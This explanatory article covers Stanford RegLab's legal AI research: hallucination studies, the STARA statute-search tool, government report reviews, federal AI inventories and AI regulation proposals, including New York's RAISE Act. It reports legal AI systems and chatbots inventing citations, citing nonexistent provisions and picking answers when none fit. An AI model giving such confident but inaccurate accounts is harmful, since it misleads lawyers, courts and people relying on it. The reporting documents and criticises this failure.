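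*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports less reassuring results for eight research systems that answer questions from a fixed set of laws. The best, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8 percent of its answers about a national civil code and in 20 percent of those about the European Union's data protection law. The worst did so in nearly half.

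General chatbots haven't steadily improved either. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. About 25 percent of the early models' citations were invented or had the wrong case name. That rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether language models decline to choose a legal authority when none is suitable. Six low-cost models were given lists of legal holdings and asked which one a court had cited. When the right holding was missing, the models still picked one 38 to 86 percent of the time, although "none of these" was an option.

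Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in that tracker involve people representing themselves. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. A definition of hallucination limited to invented cases would exclude those errors.

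### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

RegLab also builds legal AI, mostly for governments that need to search more text than their staff can read. Many old property deeds in California contain racial covenants, clauses that bar sale to people of a given race. Courts can no longer enforce these clauses, but they remain in the records. A 2021 state law, AB 1466, requires counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County alone has more than 24 million deed documents.

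*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes the language model that RegLab trained for the county. Keyword searches are crude because a word like "white" could be a buyer's race or surname. In the team's tests, keyword searches had a false positive rate of 28.9 percent, while the trained model produced no false positives. The model could still make mistakes across millions of pages, so it matters that the county kept legal review of every redaction.

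### How STARA reads a legal code

Finding every law of a certain kind is hard. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) for this kind of search. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, explains how it works.

STARA first divides a legal code into its smallest numbered parts, then combines or splits them into passages of roughly 1,000 words. Many provisions make no sense alone. For example, one item in the US Code is only a phrase about cost savings from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". STARA therefore attaches the headings above each passage, the definitions of its terms and any opening words it depends on. This context makes it clear that the "Corporation" is a federal development finance agency and that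 the item is part of a plan the president must send to Congress.

A user then describes what to look for, such as any law that requires a report, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually narrows the code to several thousand candidates. The language model classifies each one separately as relevant or not, gives its reasons and extracts details the user asked for. Ordinary RAG tools select a few promising documents and summarize them, which works for answering a single question but not for compiling a complete list.

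The researchers judged the lists by precision, the share of flagged provisions that really require a report, and recall, the share of real requirements that the tool found. If a city's laws require ten reports and a tool flags 12 provisions, nine of them correctly, its precision is nine out of 12, or 75 percent, and its recall is nine out of ten, or 90 percent.

To estimate recall, the team checked whether STARA found the items on existing lists compiled by people, and reviewed the apparent misses by hand. For precision, they checked a random sample of 50 results from each search.

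| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

General-purpose tools from early 2025 did far worse than STARA on federal crimes. Google's Gemini Deep Research had 89 percent precision but only 14 percent recall, and OpenAI's Deep Research had 88 percent precision and 4 percent recall. Westlaw's tool for surveying laws had 42 percent precision and 7 percent recall, and it cited 121 provisions that do not exist. Much of STARA's advantage comes from preparing the text. The same model had 58 percent precision with only basic instructions and no added context.

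STARA's own figures are a little less certain than they look. If 49 of 50 sampled results are correct, the true precision could still be about 90 percent. The recall estimate could also be too high, because the people who made the earlier lists often searched by keyword, as STARA does, and may have missed the same oddly worded laws.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which Ho co-wrote, supports this with a harder test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The answer key came from a survey that takes US Department of Labor lawyers more than six months. STARA was 83 percent accurate, compared with 64 percent for Lexis+ AI and 58 percent for Westlaw's survey tool. STARA's recall fell to 87 percent, partly because the keyword filter had discarded relevant laws before they reached the model.

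The researchers then checked the 181 laws that STARA had apparently reported in error and found that 135 were real laws the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. They did not rescore the commercial tools in the same way, which is a weakness in a study by people testing their own product. But this doesn't change the ranking. Even if all 97 of the apparent false positives from Lexis+ AI had been correct, its score would have reached only about 70 percent.

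### Deciding which requirements to cut

In November 2024, San Francisco voters ordered a review of the city's many commissions, but no complete list of them existed. STARA searched the city's codes and resolutions, nearly 16 million words, in 20 minutes at a computing cost of $0.86. Surani and colleagues estimated that the same work would take 8 to 13 hours by hand and cost about $3,000.

The city next used STARA to find every report that its laws require departments to write. There were 528, up from about 177 in 2000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The city could amend 488 of them by ordinance, since voters had approved some of the others and some were already under revision. In June 2025 City Attorney David Chiu proposed deleting 140 and merging or otherwise changing 34, or 36 percent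 of the 488. One report concerned sidewalk newspaper racks that the city had already removed. The proposal then went to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature.

New York took up the idea in July 2026 with an executive order to remove outdated requirements. RegLab helped create the AI tools for the effort, according to The New York Times' *Fax and Telegram?* (2026). When the state proposed a partnership, Ho had already begun a nationwide review of the reports, task forces and councils that states require. He said he had not seen another executive order that "really kick-starts a process like this".

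Ho also told The New York Times that some reports are important regardless of how many people read them. A report on public spending, for instance, may sit unread for years until something goes wrong. But he said that writing reports hardly anyone reads takes up civil servants' time and can demoralize them.

STARA can list the requirements, but it can't determine which ones are worth keeping. In San Francisco, the City Attorney's Office made that selection with the departments that write the reports. Those departments know which reports are obsolete, but they also benefit from less paperwork and scrutiny, so the Board's vote is an important check. The proposal left 64 percent of the amendable requirements unchanged, including reports on how the city manages bond money. In New York, an executive order can start a review, but only the legislature can repeal a statutory requirement.

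## Advising government on AI and assessing proposals to regulate it

Before RegLab built AI tools for San Francisco and New York, Ho co-wrote a report on how much AI the federal government was already using. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, commissioned the report. Ho's co-authors were David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court.

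Ho and his colleagues released *Government by Algorithm* in February 2020. According to Stanford Law School, the report combined a survey of the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies with case studies of seven agencies and an analysis of the legal problems. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), including Ho, recall in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some thirty Stanford students worked on the survey for over a year. The students had to deal with hundreds of agencies and officials, who had very different ideas of what counts as AI.

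They found that 64 of the 142 agencies, or 45 percent, had adopted or experimented with AI, MeriTalk reported. Route Fifty's *Where to find AI in federal agencies* (2020) reported 157 separate uses, most often in law enforcement, health and financial regulation. The team left out 21 military and intelligence organizations, according to Bloomberg Law, and agencies with fewer than 400 employees.

The main recommendation of *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) was that agencies develop their own technical staff. Agency employees had built 53 percent of the tools, and the team wrote that many of the most compelling ones came from these "public-spirited technologists" rather than from contractors. The team rated only 15 percent of the uses as highly sophisticated, as VentureBeat reported in *Only 15% of AI federal agencies use is highly sophisticated*,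 and warned that government could fall further behind the private sector.

The report also dealt with a conflict over openness. An official who denies someone benefits generally has to explain why, but the results of many advanced AI tools can't be fully explained. Publishing the technical details might help in a benefits program. In law enforcement it could help offenders avoid detection, according to *Use of AI systems by US government agencies*, a summary by the Scottish accountants' body ICAS. In December 2020, ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed issues for agencies to consider when they adopt AI.

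Ho also co-wrote a white paper on a National Research Cloud, a proposed shared resource of computing power and federal data for researchers.

### NAIAC and other advisory posts

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president on US competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the workforce and the management of the government's AI initiative. Congress also asked for a report after the first year and then every three years.

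Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Ho on April 14, 2022, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor* (2022). He was one of the first 27 members, who served three-year terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's list of members includes seven academics and twelve people from technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies with a stake in federal AI policy therefore had a large share of the seats.

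A committee's advice is hard to trace to one member. The best lead to Ho's own contribution is a July 2023 guide from NAIAC's working group on regulation and executive action, which covers the reasons for regulating AI, the ways to do it and the difficulties. Guha and colleagues reused short passages from the guide and disclosed that one of them had drafted it. The drafter was probably either Ho, the only one of them among the committee's first members, or Christie Lawrence, a law student who helped him with NAIAC work. The guide's file name includes the word "non-decisional", which suggests that it didn't commit the full committee to anything.

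Ho's term would have run until about spring 2025. The biography on his Stanford website lists NAIAC among his past posts. It also mentions the CodeX Prize, so it dates from April 2026 or later. The table combines this biography with Stanford's announcements.

| Advisory post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Public member, ACUS | by April 2022; since ended |
| Member, NAIAC | appointed April 2022; since ended |
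| Special advisor, American Bar Association Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence | appointed August 2023; since ended |
| Senior Advisor on Responsible AI, US Department of Labor | dates unclear; since ended |
| Member, Committee on National Statistics, National Academies | dates unclear; since ended |
| Member, California's Gubernatorial Innovation Council and Emerging Technology Accelerator | current in 2026 |

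Students contributed to some of this work. Lawrence told the podcast Stanford Legal about projects with RegLab and a law school clinic that advised the Department of Labor on responsible AI.

### Whether agencies followed their orders

A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, much like the list that Ho's students had compiled. In "The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance" (2023), Ho, Lawrence and Isaac Cui, another law student, looked at whether agencies had done so. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI had published an inventory.

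The researchers thought the order's unclear definition of AI might be one reason for the failures. For example, the ACUS report had described in 2020 the system that Customs and Border Protection uses to scan travelers' faces. The agency at first refused to classify the system publicly as AI, and the Department of Homeland Security's inventory still omitted it in September 2023. The department had added it by August 2024, after academics pointed out the omission. Small agencies also had more trouble complying than large ones, so a lack of staff probably caused some of the failures.

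This study won Ho his second best-paper award of 2023, at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The news site FedScoop then ran a series of investigations based on it, according to Stanford Law School.

In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventories, five times the 2023 figure, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Some of that increase must reflect better reporting, so it isn't a reliable measure of how fast agencies adopted AI. The inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

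Ho testified on AI in government before the Senate's homeland security committee on May 16, 2023. Guha and colleagues cite his testimony for the point that AI could make agencies more efficient and help them manage programs that people depend on. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds RegLab, says that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a later budget office memorandum included recommendations from the testimony. It doesn't say which ones, though it says that RegLab generally recommends talent exchanges, digital infrastructure and public investment. Ho's influence on the two documents is therefore plausible but hard to check.

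President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the memorandum that April. Agencies have continued the inventories, but they were already required to produce them before Ho testified.

### The regulatory alignment problem

On the day of Ho's testimony, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told another Senate panel that the government should license advanced AI. Ho and ten co-authors responded to this and similar proposals, first in a short brief and then in the 2024 paper. Neel Guha, who was studying law and computer science at Stanford, led the work with Lawrence.

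AI researchers use "alignment problem" for the risk that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want. The paper argues that regulation has the same problem, in two forms. In a "regulatory mismatch", a rule fails to reduce the harm that prompted it. In a "value conflict", a rule serves one goal at the expense of another.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), the short brief, illustrates the mismatch with a federal guideline that employers should hire people from a protected group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the majority group. If a company hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should hire at least 40 of every 100 women. But software that strictly enforces that figure starts to look like a quota, which discrimination law disfavors. Its example of a value conflict is the tension between privacy and checks for racial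 bias, which Ho had encountered in his work on tax audits.

The paper's most contentious example is biological weapons. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that chatbots could suggest viruses capable of causing a pandemic and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They argued that policymakers might do more good by policing the laboratories that synthesize DNA than by restricting language models. The advice about laboratories is still sensible, but the comparison used chatbots from 2023. Today's models can do far more than repeat what is in an encyclopedia, so the comparison is weak evidence about them.

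### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues examined four ways to regulate AI, asking whether the technology to comply with each one exists and whether government could enforce it.

**Disclosure** means that developers tell the public about their systems, to help people choose products and to bring harms to light. Some of the information may be impossible to produce, because researchers don't agree on how to explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Government would also have to check what companies publish. With food labels, federal agencies stopped testing random samples, and GAO concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. If disclosure is required, Guha and colleagues would prefer test results to training data. A doctor deciding whether to trust an AI diagnosis, for example, needs to know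 how often the system is wrong.

With **registration**, developers report to the government instead, and nobody may use an unregistered model. Regulators could then see who has built what, and could tell when several reports of harm concern the same model. Deciding which models to include is difficult. Many proposals would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but a developer could train several models just below that threshold and combine their answers, and better methods keep making small models more capable. A broad rule could overwhelm regulators with paperwork, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone had over 120,000 models when the paper was written. Enforcement may also be weak. In a sample of clinical trials, which sponsors must register, almost 55 percent broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

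**Licensing** would require a developer to get approval before building or releasing a system, to guarantee a minimum level of safety. Regulators can design a crash test because they know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it is much harder to choose a test for it. Developers also update their models often, and someone would have to decide which updates need a new license. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, so licensing can work for narrow products. But a regulator of general-purpose models would need experts, and fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government.

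Guha and colleagues also worried that licensing would protect large companies from competition, because small ones might not be able to afford it. They noted that several companies had spoken in favor of licensing and might profit from it.

Auditing means checking whether a system works as claimed and follows the rules. Auditors need agreed standards, which take a long time to write. Federal researchers, for example, began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but US airports didn't all collect ten fingerprints from visitors until 2008. New York City required bias audits of hiring software before such standards existed, and had to delay enforcement twice while it clarified what to measure.

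Auditors also need to be independent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but let people read the audit only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In randomized trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when the government paid them than when the company they inspected did. The paper also cites Ho's experiment with food inspectors as evidence that auditors need training to agree with one another.

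The paper is less hostile to regulation than its title might suggest. Its first recommendation is a system for reporting "adverse events", such as a wrong diagnosis by medical AI, so that government learns about harms as they emerge. The brief adds that "lightweight" registration could support this, and Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, had called for a national registry of large models in 2023. Ho and his co-authors also recommended that government oversee private auditors, much as a board inspects accounting firms. They advised against a new agency for all AI, since at least eight agencies already regulate some of it. They also warned lawmakers not to assume that engineers can settle what words like "fairness" mean, because defining them partly involves choosing between values.

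### The supporters' reply

Supporters of stronger rules can answer that the missing technology won't appear until the law demands it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on making AI systems comply with the law, calls for more openness about how developers make legal design choices, registration of models, and firmer rules to ensure that companies test their systems adequately. It argues that such rules are critical to giving developers a reason to build the technical abilities that compliance requires.

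Guha and colleagues' own history of accounting gives this argument some support. US regulators required public companies to have audits after the 1929 stock market crash, but the first official body to write accounting standards was not created until 1938–39. If Congress had waited for good standards, it might have waited a long time. But accountants already had decades of practice by then, and audits still failed to prevent the Enron scandal.

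Another objection to regulation is that it could help China overtake the United States. Guha and colleagues raise this concern about both disclosure and licensing. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that removing safeguards to win a race doesn't make a country secure, and that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation.

These replies are most convincing on the technical obstacles, since companies do invest in what the law requires. They are less convincing on enforcement, because a legal duty doesn't give an agency the staff to check compliance. Ho had seen this problem when the government failed to get its own agencies to publish a list.

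### What New York adopted

New York has since had to choose among these tools. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

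| Tool | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish a safety protocol | Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; all covered developers publish a report on each new model |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of their owners and contacts; the state publishes a list of those that have filed |
| Licensing | No license, but a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No license and no ban |
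| Auditing | Independent audit every year | None required |

New York therefore adopted disclosure and a light form of registration, but not licensing or auditing. Large developers must file their statement before operating in the state, but they don't need the regulator to approve their models.

The amended act also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which resembles the paper's first recommendation but covers much less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the incidents, which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A wrong diagnosis or an invented court case would usually not count. The state gave enforcement to a new office in its financial regulator, which is close to the paper's advice to build on existing agencies.

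In other ways the act has the weaknesses that Guha and colleagues described. It relies on a computing threshold, although it counts later training as well as initial training. The revenue threshold spares small companies but could miss a little-known one with a powerful model, as OpenAI was before it released ChatGPT.

The most serious weakness is probably the lack of audits. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false information. But without an independent check, the regulator may struggle to tell when a company's report is false. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress or the courts block it. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.
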